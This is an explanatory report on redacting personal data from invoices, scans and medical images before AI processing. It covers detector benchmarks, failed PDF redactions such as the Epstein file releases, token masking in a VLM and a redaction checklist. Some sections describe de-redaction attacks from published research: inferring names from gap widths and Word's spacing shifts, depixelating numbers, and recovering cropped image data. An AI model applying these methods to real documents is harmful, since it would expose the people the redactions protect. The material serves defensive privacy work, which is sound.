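| GLiNER-multi-PII | 0.245 | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER PII | 0.288 | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend PII | 0.304 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| Google DLP | 0.076 | 100% | 97.6% |
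| **VLM-based** | | | |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.012 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.073 | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.044 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.090 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with code tool | 0.249 | 96.8% | 77.5% |

The code tool let GPT-5.5 write and run programs to crop and enlarge parts of the page before it answered. This nearly tripled its localisation F1, from 0.090 to 0.249, but 96.8 per cent of pages still leaked at least one critical identifier under the strict rule. The leaking pages had an average of 5.5 unmatched critical identifiers each.

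The OCR-based systems failed partly because OCR missed some critical items. Amazon's Textract, which seven of the nine systems used, missed 14.6 per cent of them, and Tesseract missed 17.9 per cent. Better text detection alone can do little about those items. Several products also had no category for linkage keys. Amazon Comprehend, as configured for the test, could label Ms Reyes's name but not her patient number. Even systems with a full list of categories leaked linkage keys on more than 96 per cent of the pages that had them.

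Among the VLMs, Qwen3 produced fully valid output for only 67 per cent of pages and InternVL3 for only 54 per cent. An operator can limit the damage by holding back any page whose output does not parse. A correctly formatted list of misplaced boxes is more dangerous, because nothing in the output shows the error.

### How much would stay readable

The 96.8 per cent figure overstates how often a whole identifier would remain visible, in small part because boxes had to have the required label to count. When Vijaya Kumar and colleagues accepted boxes with any label, the range across systems changed from 96.8–100 per cent to 94.5–100 per cent.

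The required overlap matters far more. Suppose "Ana Reyes" occupies an area 200 pixels wide and 20 tall. A box with a three-pixel margin on every side hides the name completely, but its IoU is 4,000 / 5,356, just under the required 0.75, so the benchmark counts it as a leak. A box of the right height that stops 40 pixels before the end of the name has an IoU of 0.80 and passes, although the last letter or two remain visible. The rule is suitable for comparing how precisely systems draw boxes, but it doesn't reliably show whether a reader could still see the name.

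In the error analysis, GPT-5.5 with the code tool failed to match 2,549 of the 4,315 critical items when labels were ignored. For 98.9 per cent of those, it had drawn a box that overlapped the item but not closely enough to count as a match. Only 0.9 per cent, or about 23 items, had no overlapping box. Even if each of these was on a different page, only about 5 per cent of pages would have had a completely uncovered critical identifier.

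The true leak rate for this system therefore lies between a few per cent and more than 90 per cent. The paper doesn't narrow the range further, because it counts a box as a failure whether it covers a tenth of a name or all of it with a wide margin. Lowering the required IoU to 0.50 reduces the measured leak rate to 77.5 per cent, but a box can pass that test and still leave half the name visible.

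The number of critical items left without any overlapping box has fallen quickly. By the same calculation, it was about 670 for GPT-5.4, about 150 for GPT-5.5, and about 23 for GPT-5.5 with the code tool. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. The instructions also limited the VLMs' performance by telling them to draw tight boxes and to omit an item if they were unsure of its type. An operator who cares most about preventing leaks should ask for looser boxes and for items to be included even when their type is uncertain.

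These results suggest an easy improvement, enlarging every box before hiding what is under it. LeakageBench would penalise wide margins, but they would probably cover many of the partly exposed items. Another option is to use the VLM to identify private text, then find that text in the OCR output to get its coordinates. Where OCR could not read the item, the redaction program can use the VLM's own box.

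The benchmark has no heavily handwritten, medical or non-English pages, so we can learn little from its results about the clinic's photographed note. It also treats each page separately, but a reader can combine a first name on one page with a surname on the next.

### From single items to whole pages

If a detector finds each item with probability *r*, and its misses are independent of one another, the chance that a page with *n* items leaks at least one is

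page-level leakage = 1 − rⁿ

If each page has nine critical identifiers, which is close to the LeakageBench average, a detector with 95 per cent recall misses at least one on 37 per cent of pages. To reduce that to 1 per cent of pages, the detector needs a recall of about 99.9 per cent.

Misses are rarely independent. A blurred page may hide all its personal data from the detector, or the detector may miss the same unusual surname each time it appears. If misses cluster on a few pages, fewer pages leak personal data, but each leaks more. The share of pages that leak ranges from 5 per cent, if the detector finds everything on 95 per cent of pages and nothing on the rest, to 45 per cent, if no page has more than one miss.

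| Recall | All misses on the same pages | Independent misses | Never two on a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 37% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

An operator therefore has to count the leaking pages in a test set instead of calculating their number from recall. A person can often recognise a bad scan at a glance, so if most misses cluster on such pages, reviewing those pages removes most of the leaks.

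The number of identifiers per page matters too. Suppose half the pages have one identifier and half have 17, so the average is still nine. With 95 per cent recall and independent misses, 5 per cent of the sparse pages leak and 58 per cent of the dense ones do. The overall rate is about 32 per cent, slightly lower than before, but nearly all the leaks are on dense pages. An operator with limited time should check those pages first.

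The risk also grows with the length of the document. If each page independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking personal data, a ten-page file has a nearly 10 per cent chance of leaking some.

### Training a model for the task

General-purpose models have had little training in drawing boxes around private text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, trained one for this task. Their system, VisShield, starts from Kosmos-2.5, a VLM that could already read text in images and give its position. They printed invented names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and other details on 20,000 photographs and medical images. A program placed the text, so they had the correct boxes without drawing any by hand.

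Each training example paired an image with an instruction that defined what counted as private, usually with an example of the format. If the instruction mentioned only names, the correct answer contained only the boxes around names. The resulting model can follow a new definition without retraining. It scored an F1 of about 0.89 on passport numbers, a type absent from its training, and about 0.98 on phone numbers in a new format. An operator could therefore add the clinic's own style of patient number to the instruction.

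VisShield reached an F1 of 0.97 for names and an average IoU of 0.91 on artificial images like those it was trained on. Tesseract combined with the language model Llama 2 7B scored 0.70 and 0.67 on the same task. On human-annotated real photographs, VisShield's F1 dropped to 0.70 for phone numbers and 0.72 for names. It scored 0.89 to 0.94 on handwriting, but that test used only 20 images.

Training appears to improve the boxes considerably, at least for text that resembles the training examples. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training, because Llama 2 is an old and fairly weak text detector and the paper gives no score for Kosmos-2.5 before training. Chen and colleagues also report an average IoU close to zero for Presidio, which is hard to reconcile with LeakageBench, where Presidio's localisation F1 was 0.448 at the looser threshold. Differences in how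 the two teams set up Presidio or matched its boxes may explain the discrepancy.

The lower score on real photographs is the more useful result for an operator. A clinic that trained a detector on artificial invoices would need to test it on real ones, with their creases, stamps and poor scans, before relying on its score.

### Burned-in text in medical images

Hospitals and researchers have worked on this problem for longer than most. They store scans as DICOM files, which combine an image with a header that lists details such as the patient's name and date of birth. Some machines also write those details into the image itself as burned-in text, which stays visible after the header is deleted.

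*Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025) says that burned-in text is rare in most types of scan but more likely in X-rays and mammograms, especially digitised film. *Open Platform for the De-Identification of Burned-in Texts* adds ultrasound to the list, and says that clinics rarely remove such text in routine work because they lack free, easy-to-use tools.

Early software often blanked out fixed areas of the image where a given machine usually printed the patient's name. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, such rules can fail when the machine's manufacturer or model changes. People also miss text, such as a faint date in an unexpected place on a chest X-ray.

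The header is a better clue, because it often contains the details a detector is looking for. Wilson describes how Presidio takes the patient information from each scan's header and searches the image for those values. It can then find a surname that its general model would not recognise. The clinic could do the same with its invoices, since its billing system holds Ms Reyes's name, patient number and treatment dates. This doesn't help with people who aren't in the system, such as a relative named in a handwritten note.

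A public competition shows how an overall score can hide failures on burned-in text. In *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), ten teams removed artificial patient details from the scans of 322 patients and scored between 97.91 and 99.93 per cent. The winning team, which used Presidio on the pixels, made errors on 11 of the 15 burned-in items. This hardly affected its score, because the other 581,250 actions concerned headers or images that should have stayed unchanged. When Pei and colleagues gave each type of action equal weight, the winner's score fell to 92.39 per cent.

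Four teams made no errors on the 15 items, but 15 items are too few to show that their methods are reliable. The failures included a name that was only half removed. One program also deleted "SEMI-UPRIGHT", which describes the patient's position and doesn't identify anyone.

### Raising recall and paying for it

An operator can reduce misses by running two detectors and hiding whatever either one finds. If each has 95 per cent recall and they fail independently, together they find 99.75 per cent of items, and the chance of missing at least one item on a page with nine drops from 37 to about 2 per cent. If the second detector misses half of what the first one missed, combined recall is only 97.5 per cent and the chance of a miss on that page is about 20 per cent. Two text detectors that use the same OCR output tend to fail together. An OCR-based detector and a VLM are a better pair, because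 the VLM may read text that OCR could not, and the OCR program usually gives more reliable coordinates.

Running both an OCR program and a VLM on everything takes time and money. Truong and colleagues suggest using the VLM to check only the passages that the OCR program read with low confidence. In their tests, the VLM helped on images with partly hidden text, but on clear text it added 33 to 76 per cent to the processing time without improving recall.

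Lowering the detection threshold also raises recall. *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) describes a program that compares burned-in text with sensitive values from the header and deletes anything more than 49 per cent similar. The program can catch a name with several misread letters, but it will also delete some harmless words. The operator also has to check the OCR settings, because a low threshold in the text detector may not help if the software discards uncertain words before the search begins.

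Human reviewers can catch some of the remaining errors, depending on what they are shown. Pei and colleagues point out that reviewers who check only the items a detector has flagged will correct false alarms but may never see what it missed. One participant in the competition suggested giving each item a likelihood so that reviewers could also check those just below the threshold. For the riskiest pages, a person should look at the whole page with the proposed boxes drawn on it. In a 2026 project at NA-MIC Project Week, a series of medical-imaging development events, reviewers correct the boxes and masks, and the software then processes the file again for another check.

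All these measures hide more than necessary. Hiding more does not guarantee better recall, because a detector can black out the wrong things. In the follow-up study by Truong and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-VL 7B often flagged the words "PATIENT NAME" on images with no name beside them. In the competition, one team wrongly altered 864 of the 29,471 images that should have stayed unchanged, and still made errors on eight of the 15 burned-in items.

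Removing all text from a medical image is the safest approach, but it also discards measurements and the markers that distinguish left from right. Kline and colleagues propose moving the text to a separate file so that people who need it can still read it. They also warn that redacting with black boxes can disturb software that later analyses the scan. Researchers who removed facial features from head-and-neck CT scans, for example, found that software outlined organs near the altered areas less accurately.

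How much over-redaction the clinic can accept depends on what the invoice will be used for. A model needs the total and the due date to draft a payment reminder, so the clinic can hide every name, treatment date and other number, then add Ms Reyes's details to the letter afterwards. An insurer checking the claim needs the treatments, their dates and a way to identify the patient. Hiding too much would make the invoice useless to the insurer, so the clinic would do better to spend its reviewers' time on pages going to insurers.

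## Removing text and image regions so that they cannot be recovered

After deciding which parts of the invoice to hide, the clinic has to delete them from the file. Covering them on the page isn't enough, because a file can hold much more than appears on the screen. The clinic also has to consider what readers can still infer from the visible page, such as from the space a deleted name took up.

### Boxes drawn over live text

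The clerk made the most basic redaction mistake by only drawing a rectangle over the relative's name. The name is still in the text layer, so a reader can copy it from under the box.

In December 2025, the US Justice Department published files in which some redaction boxes covered text without removing it. The Epstein Files Transparency Act, passed that year, required the department to release its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender, and to redact his victims' names and private information. Within days, readers discovered that they could copy text from under some of the boxes. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* reports that the newspaper also tried this and easily recovered some of the text.

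One affected document was an exhibit from a civil case in which the US Virgin Islands sued two executors of Epstein's estate. In an article published before it had the department's answer, the Washington Examiner suggested that department officials had drawn black boxes instead of using Adobe Acrobat's redaction tool. The department replied that parties to the civil case had applied those redactions. If so, the department released the file without correcting their mistake, which a copy-and-paste test would have revealed. An organisation that releases other people's documents needs to test the redactions already in the files as well as its own.

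Some redaction products have had the same flaw. In *Story Beyond the Eye* (2023), Bland, Iyer and Levchenko tested 11 popular PDF redaction tools and found that two, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, left the full text under the box. Both vendors fixed it after the researchers reported it.

Bland and colleagues also searched RECAP, a public archive of about ten million US court documents. They found 6,541 names that anyone could copy from under the redaction boxes in 710 documents, many of which exposed entire paragraphs. Their three other collections, mostly government reports and records, had no boxes of this kind.

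Text can also survive in parts of a file that people overlook when redacting. Bland and colleagues mention a contract between the European Union and AstraZeneca whose PDF bookmarks disclosed funding information, and a deposition whose index revealed words missing from the main text. PDFs can also contain comments, form entries and attachments. Some programs save changes by adding them to the end of the file, which leaves the earlier version of the page in the file.

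### Names that nobody covered

The Justice Department's larger problem was personal data that it had not redacted at all. On 30 January 2026 it released the largest of its 12 sets of Epstein files. Three days later, a department lawyer told a court that "human or technical error" had contributed to the exposure of survivors' identities, according to *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster DW. The department said it would take down the flagged documents, redact them and republish them.

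In July, DW reported that dozens of files still contained names, faces, email addresses and other details that could identify survivors, witnesses or informants. Its journalists had compared two copies of the archive using hashes, short codes that are calculated from a file's contents and change if the file changes. More than 500,000 files had disappeared between the first days of the release and mid-February. Some remaining files had new redactions, while others contained more information than before.

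The investigation also found inconsistent redactions. A name could be removed from most of a document but left elsewhere in it, and one version of a recording could conceal a detail that another disclosed. A detector with high recall does not prevent this if the operator applies its findings to only one copy. The clinic would have the same problem if it removed Ms Reyes's name from the invoice but left it in the file name or in a second scan of the same page.

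According to 10News' *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information*, the Justice Department told CNN that 500 reviewers had examined the files and that 0.1 per cent of the released pages had been found to contain unredacted information identifying victims. The release ran to millions of pages, so 0.1 per cent amounts to thousands of pages. The true share was probably higher, because the figure covers only the errors found by then.

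The department's Office of the Inspector General, an independent watchdog, told members of Congress in a letter that it began an audit on 23 April 2026 (DOJ OIG, 2026). In *Audit of the Department of Justice's Compliance*, the office lists the work as ongoing and promises a public report. The auditors plan to examine how the department collected the records, decided what to redact, and dealt with concerns after publication.

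Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in California on 26 March, which accuses the department of breaking the Privacy Act of 1974. According to the complaint, about 100 survivors were exposed. It also accuses Google of continuing to display their details after the department had removed files, including in AI Mode's answers to search queries.

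The department, Google and the AI company xAI asked the court to dismiss the claims against them, arguing that the disclosure was not willful, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*. IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a judge let five survivors' Privacy Act claim against the department go ahead. That decision does not settle whether the department broke the law. The dispute with Google shows that an organisation can't rely on fixing redactions after release, because it controls only its own copy of the file.

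### How the width of a gap reveals a name

When a redaction tool deletes the characters of a name and draws a box in their place, the words on either side usually stay where they were, so the gap is exactly as wide as the name. Letters have different widths in most fonts, so a reader can narrow down the name by comparing the gap with the width of each name that might fit.

Bland and colleagues list the letter widths in the version of Times New Roman that Microsoft Word uses by default. The font file measures them in units of 1/2,048 of the type size. An *i* is 569 units wide, for example, and an *m* is 1,593. Suppose a company publishes a report on a theft with the culprit's surname redacted, and its employees know that there were three suspects:

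| Surname | Letter widths | Total | Width in 12-point type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 1,251 + 909 + 909 | 3,069 | 6.3 mm |
| Kim | 1,479 + 569 + 1,593 | 3,641 | 7.5 mm |
| Diaz | 1,479 + 569 + 909 + 909 | 3,866 | 8.0 mm |

The width of the gap alone is enough to distinguish the three names. Lee and Kim have the same number of letters, but the *m* makes Kim more than a millimetre wider. If a fourth suspect had been called Katz, the gap could not have distinguished him from Diaz, because the letter widths in Katz also add up to 3,866.

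How much a gap reveals therefore depends heavily on how many names the reader must consider. A stranger who sees the clinic's invoice might have to choose from every name in the country, but a colleague of Ms Reyes who knows that one of her four relatives paid the bill has only four names to compare.

Numbers are safer in this respect because every digit has the same width in nearly all fonts. A box over the patient number therefore reveals how many digits it has, but not which ones.

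This method is much older than VLMs. In 2004, Claire Whelan and David Naccache worked out a redacted country name in a memo about the Iraq War by fitting images of printed letters into the gap by hand, which is slow and error-prone when there are many candidates.

### The small shifts that Word adds

A PDF can also contain position data too fine to see. Word lays out each line using its own letter widths, which differ slightly from those in the font file. When it saves a document as a PDF, it adds up these differences from left to right. Once the total passes a small threshold, it shifts the next character to compensate. In 12-point type, the smallest shift is 1/6,000 of an inch, or about 0.004 millimetres.

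The corrections to the right of a name depend partly on its letters. If a redaction tool deletes the name but leaves the rest of the line alone, those corrections stay in the file and can still help an attacker, even if the tool changes the width of the gap.

An attacker can't calculate the name directly from these positions but can test guesses against them. Edact-Ray, a program written by Bland and colleagues, takes a list of candidate names, works out the positions each would have produced, and rejects the names whose positions don't match the file. It tests 80,000 guesses a second on a laptop, so it can check all 151,671 surnames in the researchers' US list in about two seconds. If the right name is not on the list, the program may return nothing or only wrong names.

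The researchers measure the leak in bits. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates, and 13 bits reduce it by a factor of 2¹³, or 8,192. The formal measure is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the hidden name and Y is everything the redacted file still shows. H(X) is the reader's uncertainty about the name before looking at the file, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If all 151,671 surnames are equally likely, H(X) is log₂ 151,671, or 17.2 bits. Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical PDF from Word leaks about 13 bits about a surname. That leaves about 4.2 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about 18 equally likely surnames.

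Some surnames are much more common than others, which makes guessing easier. Using voter registration records from three US states to weight the names, the researchers put the initial uncertainty at 13.1 bits. They then simulated redactions in 10-point type. The table gives the bits leaked and the chance that the most common matching surname is the right one:

| Font | Width only, as in a PDF from Google Docs | Word 2007–2016 | Word 2019–2021 |
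|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | 7.8 bits, 28% | 10.8 bits, 59% | 10.4 bits, 53% |
| Arial | 7.9 bits, 28% | 10.7 bits, 58% | 10.1 bits, 51% |
| Calibri | 11.4 bits, 66% | 12.2 bits, 81% | 12.1 bits, 79% |

Calibri, which became the default font in Microsoft Office in 2007, leaks the most information because its letters have the greatest variety of widths. In Courier, where all characters are equally wide, a gap shows only the number of letters and leaks 2.7 bits. The paper's results and discussion give a success rate of 81 per cent for surnames in Calibri, but its conclusion gives 14 per cent.

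Full names are harder to guess because the first name adds uncertainty. The best result for them was 38 per cent, again in Calibri.

### What the tools removed and what they left

Nine of the 11 tools in the survey deleted the text, but all nine preserved at least the approximate width of the gap. Four of them (PdfElement, Qoppa PDF Studio, Foxit and Nitro) also preserved the small shifts. Opentext Brava and iText pdfSweep preserved the width but not the original shifts. Brava also revealed the number of characters by replacing each one with a space.

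The other three, Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com and Adobe Acrobat, appeared to turn the page into an image first, which leaves only a width measured in pixels. Adobe told the researchers that Acrobat does not work this way, but their tests indicated that it did. When the user postponed saving the file, Acrobat also kept the shifts.

Microsoft and Adobe acknowledged that the attacks were possible. When the paper came out in 2023, the researchers knew of no changes by either company that would significantly protect new redactions. Newer versions may behave differently, so an operator should test the version in use. A simple test is to redact a short name and a long one in two copies of the same line. If the words after the box are in different places, the tool preserves the width of the redacted text.

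### Attacks on published documents

The simulations assumed that the researchers knew exactly how each PDF had been made. To test the attack on real files, Bland and colleagues examined documents that US agencies had released under the Freedom of Information Act and reports by government inspectors general. They attacked only redacted names in PDFs whose spacing exactly matched one of the two Word patterns.

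Edact-Ray found at least one matching name for 348 of the remaining 769 redactions, but it rarely narrowed the choice to one. Three redactions in the Freedom of Information documents had a single match. The median number of matches was 494 in that collection and 1,081 in the inspectors' reports. Nine redactions from an archive of national security documents were easier to narrow down because they hid words for nationalities, of which there are only about 500. Five of the nine had a single match.

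In another check, the researchers took court documents where the name was still under the box, removed it properly, and then ran the attack. The right name was always among the matches. For two names that stood alone on their lines, the program returned 24 and 210 candidates, and an attacker who picked the most common name would have been wrong both times.

A stranger would usually fail to identify someone from the gap left by a redaction alone. The danger comes from people who already have a shortlist, such as a company's staff directory. Of 494 names from across the United States, probably only one or two would appear in a small firm's directory. The researchers conclude that redactions of one or two words are not secure.

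Edact-Ray mostly could not recover longer passages because they had too many possible wordings. The researchers expected language models such as GPT-4 to change this, because a model can suggest phrases that suit the context and a program can then check which ones fit the gap. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so long redactions are now less secure than they were.

### Why rasterising reduces the leak

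Rasterising a page after drawing the boxes produces a file with no characters under the boxes, no earlier versions and no record of the small shifts Word makes to character positions. The size of the gap left by the redacted text is still visible.

Rasterising rounds the width of that gap to whole pixels, so some names with different widths become impossible to tell apart. Bland and colleagues tested this on 235,560 names in 12-point Times New Roman. In the original PDFs, the names produced an average of 2,017 different widths, equivalent to 11 bits. After rasterising at 300 dots per inch, there were 252 widths, or about 8 bits. If the names were divided evenly among the widths, each width would match about 117 names before rasterising and 935 after it.

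The leak was slightly larger at 600 dots per inch (8.6 bits) because smaller pixels record the width more precisely. The researchers warn that the true leak may exceed these estimates, because letters in a rasterised image often have grey edges, and the shades can indicate where a letter sits within a pixel.

Rounding may make no difference to someone with a shortlist of names. The gaps for Lee, Kim and Diaz are about 75, 89 and 94 pixels wide at 300 dots per inch, and about 32, 39 and 41 at 130 dots per inch, the resolution of the earlier scanned invoice. A VLM would probably struggle to judge a two-pixel difference by itself, but an agent that can run code could measure it.

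Scanned documents need to be redacted before OCR is run. If the clinic runs OCR first, the hidden OCR text may keep the positions of the words around the name, and Bland and colleagues found that Acrobat's OCR output was vulnerable to their attack. Redacting the page image first means the OCR software never reads the name and can't record its exact width. The resulting PDF is still searchable.

Redaction software also has to remove the name from both layers of a scan, the image and the OCR text behind it.

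### How to end it

The surest method is to change the text before making the PDF. The US National Security Agency's guide to redacting Word documents recommends replacing the sensitive words with meaningless text in the original document before exporting it to PDF. Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure protection against leaks through the page layout.

Text that replaces a redacted name has to be the same size for every name. Typing one X for each letter reveals the name's length. A fixed label such as "[PAYER]" reveals only the person's role, which a model may need to understand an invoice.

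The program also has to lay out the line again so that the following words move to fit the label. A standard-sized box does not hide a name's width if the words on either side stay where they were. It's best to lay out the whole paragraph again, because the old line breaks can show roughly how long the name was. For example, if a short word began the next line, the name must have been too wide to leave room for it.

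For its own invoices, the clinic can do all this by having the billing software print "[PAYER]" instead of the name. This is harder with documents from elsewhere, for which the clinic has only the PDF. Courts and public bodies may also be unable to move the surrounding text, because readers rely on the rest of the page being unaltered.

In those cases, the alternative is to remove neighbouring words along with the name. An attacker then has more text to guess, but only if the extra words are hard to predict. If the box hides "Paid by" as well as the name, anyone who guesses those two words can subtract their width from the gap to get the width of the name. Removing the whole line is safer. The box should then run from margin to margin, because a box that stops at the end of the text shows how long the line was.

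Edact-Ray can also repair existing PDFs by deleting the small shifts, changing the text to a fixed-width font and rounding the gaps up to a standard size. The result looks different from the original, which many organisations will not accept. The researchers also suggest replacing the name with a false but plausible one before redacting it, so that an attacker recovers the wrong name. That could cast suspicion on an innocent person, so it seems a poor choice for medical or legal records.

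### Blurred and pixelated text

People often blur or pixelate parts of a picture because this looks less harsh than a black box. Pixelation divides the area into square blocks and fills each one with the average colour of its pixels. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Both make text hard to read, but the remaining colours still depend on the original text.

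An attacker can use the blocks in a pixelated image to check guesses about the original text. Suppose a clinic pixelates the nine-digit patient number in a screenshot, and each column of blocks covers one digit. A 1 uses less ink than an 8, so its blocks are lighter. The attacker can pixelate the ten possible digits in the same font, compare each with the first column, and then do the same for the other columns. This takes 90 comparisons, although there are a billion possible numbers. If the blocks overlap neighbouring digits, the attacker has to test pairs, but eight pairs with 100 possibilities each take only 800 comparisons.

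In *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* (2016), Steven Hill and three colleagues used this relationship to recover text from mosaiced and blurred images. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that finds the most likely sequence of letters behind a series of unclear observations. Image compression or an unfamiliar font makes the comparison less exact. Larger blocks also make recovery harder because each average covers more text, but it's difficult to know how large they need to be.

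A solid box is much safer, particularly for numbers. Its pixels are the same colour whatever the digits were, and its width reveals only how many digits there are. A box is also safer for Ms Reyes's face or the handwritten note, because a blur may leave enough shape and colour for someone who knows her to recognise either.

A redaction box has to be completely opaque. Some drawing tools have a marker that lets a little of the picture through. If a black marker is 90 per cent opaque, white paper under it keeps a tenth of its brightness, or about 26 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, while black letters stay at 0. A person may see only black on a screen, but increasing the contrast will make the letters readable.

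### Cropped pictures that keep the rest

A cropped image file can still contain data from the part that was cropped out. In March 2023, Simon Aarons and David Buchanan disclosed a flaw, nicknamed "aCropalypse", in Markup, the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones. When a user cropped a screenshot and saved it over the original, Markup wrote the smaller image at the start of the old file but did not delete the rest.

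For instance, if the original took up three megabytes and the cropped version one, the last two megabytes of the original remained after the end of the new picture. Image viewers stop reading where the new picture ends, so nobody noticed. But the leftover data was often enough to reconstruct part of the original screenshot, usually towards the bottom, because the file format stores rows from top to bottom.

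Researchers soon found a similar flaw in the Windows 11 Snipping Tool and in Snip & Sketch on Windows 10. Google and Microsoft released fixes that month, but these could not repair screenshots already shared. Some websites had removed the extra data by reprocessing uploads, while others had left the files unchanged.

Other programs keep cropped material by design. Word normally keeps the hidden parts of a cropped picture so the user can restore them, and cropping a PDF page usually changes only the area displayed. Bland and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that cropped JPEG photographs can preserve information from the uncropped image, often because some editing programs fail to update the thumbnail, a small preview stored inside the file.

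As with metadata, the leftover data and the thumbnail usually don't reach a VLM, but anyone who obtains the file could recover them. Exporting the visible pixels to a new file without copying the metadata prevents this. A screenshot of the cropped picture does much the same, provided nobody then crops the screenshot with a faulty tool.

### A checklist for one page

This procedure works for a typed PDF, a scan or a photograph. Charts need an extra check for underlying data stored in the file, and a large release needs sampling as well as a check of each page.

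| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Work on a copy and store the original where the sending program can't reach it. | Someone sends the original by mistake. |
| 2. List every place where the item appears, including the file name, bookmarks, comments, pictures and duplicate pages. | A name survives in one place after its removal from the others. |
| 3. If you have the source document, replace each item with a fixed label, lay out the paragraph again and export a new PDF. | The gap or Word's small shifts reveal the name. |
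| 4. If you have only the PDF, use a redaction tool that deletes text. For a name, remove the whole line or enough unpredictable words around it. | A reader copies the text from under the box or measures the gap. |
| 5. In scans and pictures, replace the pixels with a single opaque colour. Do not blur or pixelate them. | An attacker matches the blurred text against guesses or increases the contrast. |
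| 6. Rasterise the finished page and build a new file from the image alone. For a picture, export the visible pixels. | Hidden text, earlier versions, cropped areas, thumbnails or metadata stay in the file. |
| 7. If the page has to be searchable, delete any old OCR text and run OCR on the finished image. | The old text layer still contains the name or its exact position. |
| 8. Open the new file in a different program, copy all the text and search for the removed items. Then look at the page with the contrast turned up. | The tool has hidden something without removing it. |
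| 9. Ask someone who knows the likely names whether the gaps and the remaining words point to one of them. | A reader with a shortlist works out who it is. |
| 10. Send this file, and only this file, to the model or the recipient. | The service extracts the hidden content from the original again. |

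## Choosing where to hide data: before the model, inside it or in its answer

Following the redaction checklist produces a file without the private details, which protects Ms Reyes whatever happens to the file afterwards. But some recipients need those details. An insurer's model, for example, can't match a claim to a patient without a name or number. The clinic or the insurer may therefore want to give the model the whole page and hide the private details later, either by suppressing the visual tokens that represent them or by stopping the model from repeating them in its answer.

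### Who can see what

The three choices differ in how many people and programs handle the full page:

| Where the data is hidden | Who receives the full image | What the model's internal states contain | What the logs may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pixels, before the model runs | Only the clinic | Nothing about the hidden items except what the rest of the page suggests | The redacted page |
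| In the visual tokens, inside the model | Whoever runs the model | Everything up to the point of suppression, and perhaps traces after it | The full image |
| In the answer | Whoever runs the model | Everything | The full image, and the unfiltered answer if logging comes before filtering |

Destroying the pixels requires no trust in the company that runs the model, but it works only for items that the detector found. Suppressing visual tokens depends on the same detector to identify which tokens to suppress. It also requires control over the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial service don't have, so the clinic would have to run an open model on its own computers.

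Filtering the answer requires the least preparation and the most trust, because it hides information only from the person who reads the answer.

### Masking visual tokens

*Vision Token Masking Alone Cannot Prevent PHI Leakage in Medical Document OCR* (Young, 2025) is the main test of the second option. PHI stands for protected health information, the US legal term for identifiable patient data. Young ran DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM built to turn page images into text, on 100 synthetic medical bills. Each bill had seven identifiers: a name, date of birth, address, medical record number, social security number, email address and account number.

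The program that generated the bills also recorded the position of every identifier, so the experiment needed no detector. As the model processed each bill, Young's software replaced the vectors for the image patches under each identifier with a filler vector. Young tried seven versions of this mask at different points in the model, several of which also covered neighbouring patches.

| Where the mask was | Share of patches or tokens replaced | Identifiers hidden |
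|---|---|---|
| End of the first encoder | 33.7–65.0% | 42.9% |
| Compression layers after that encoder | 47.5–65.0% | 42.9% |
| Both of the model's encoders | 30.9% and 41.0% | 42.9% |
| Projector | 75.0–99.0% | 42.9% |
| Three layers of the first encoder at once | 93.0% | 14.3%, with damaged output |

The figure of 42.9 per cent represents three of the seven identifiers. In every stable run, the name, date of birth and address disappeared from the output for all the bills, while the other four identifiers remained. Widening the mask made no difference until it damaged the output. In one run with damaged output, the model wrote about 42,000 characters instead of the usual 2,000.

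Young's explanation is that the language model infers the short identifiers from context. The model has seen enough similar forms to fill a gap after the label "Medical Record Number" with a number in the right format. This would explain an invented number, but Young counted an identifier as leaked only if the output contained its exact value. Context might reveal an email address made from the patient's name, but it can't reveal a random account number. The chance of guessing a random eight-digit record number is one in 100 million, and the model would have had to guess correctly on every bill.

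The correct numbers must therefore have reached the language model. They may have leaked between patches, since by the encoder's last layer the vectors around an account number may already contain information about its digits. Replacing only the vectors directly under the number would leave that information in place. Young shows this kind of mixing in a diagram of the compression layers and warns there that masking after compression can't fully remove the signal.

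Leakage between patches is a less convincing explanation for the projector result. With 99 per cent of the tokens replaced (another passage in the paper gives 87 per cent for the same run), the model still wrote about as much text as usual, including all four identifiers. For leakage to explain this, the remaining 1 per cent of tokens would have had to contain nearly the whole bill. It seems more likely that part of the page bypassed the mask.

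The paper's description of the grid suggests how that could have happened. It gives a 40-by-40 grid for a tile 1,024 pixels wide divided into patches 16 pixels wide, but the grid should be 64 by 64. If the software used the wrong grid, it would have masked the wrong patches. It may also have masked only some of the tiles that the model splits a large page into. Young checked how many tokens the software replaced, but that count doesn't show whether they were the right ones. Blacking out the same boxes in the image and running the unmodified model would help separate these explanations. If the numbers disappeared from the model's output, the mask had been letting them through.

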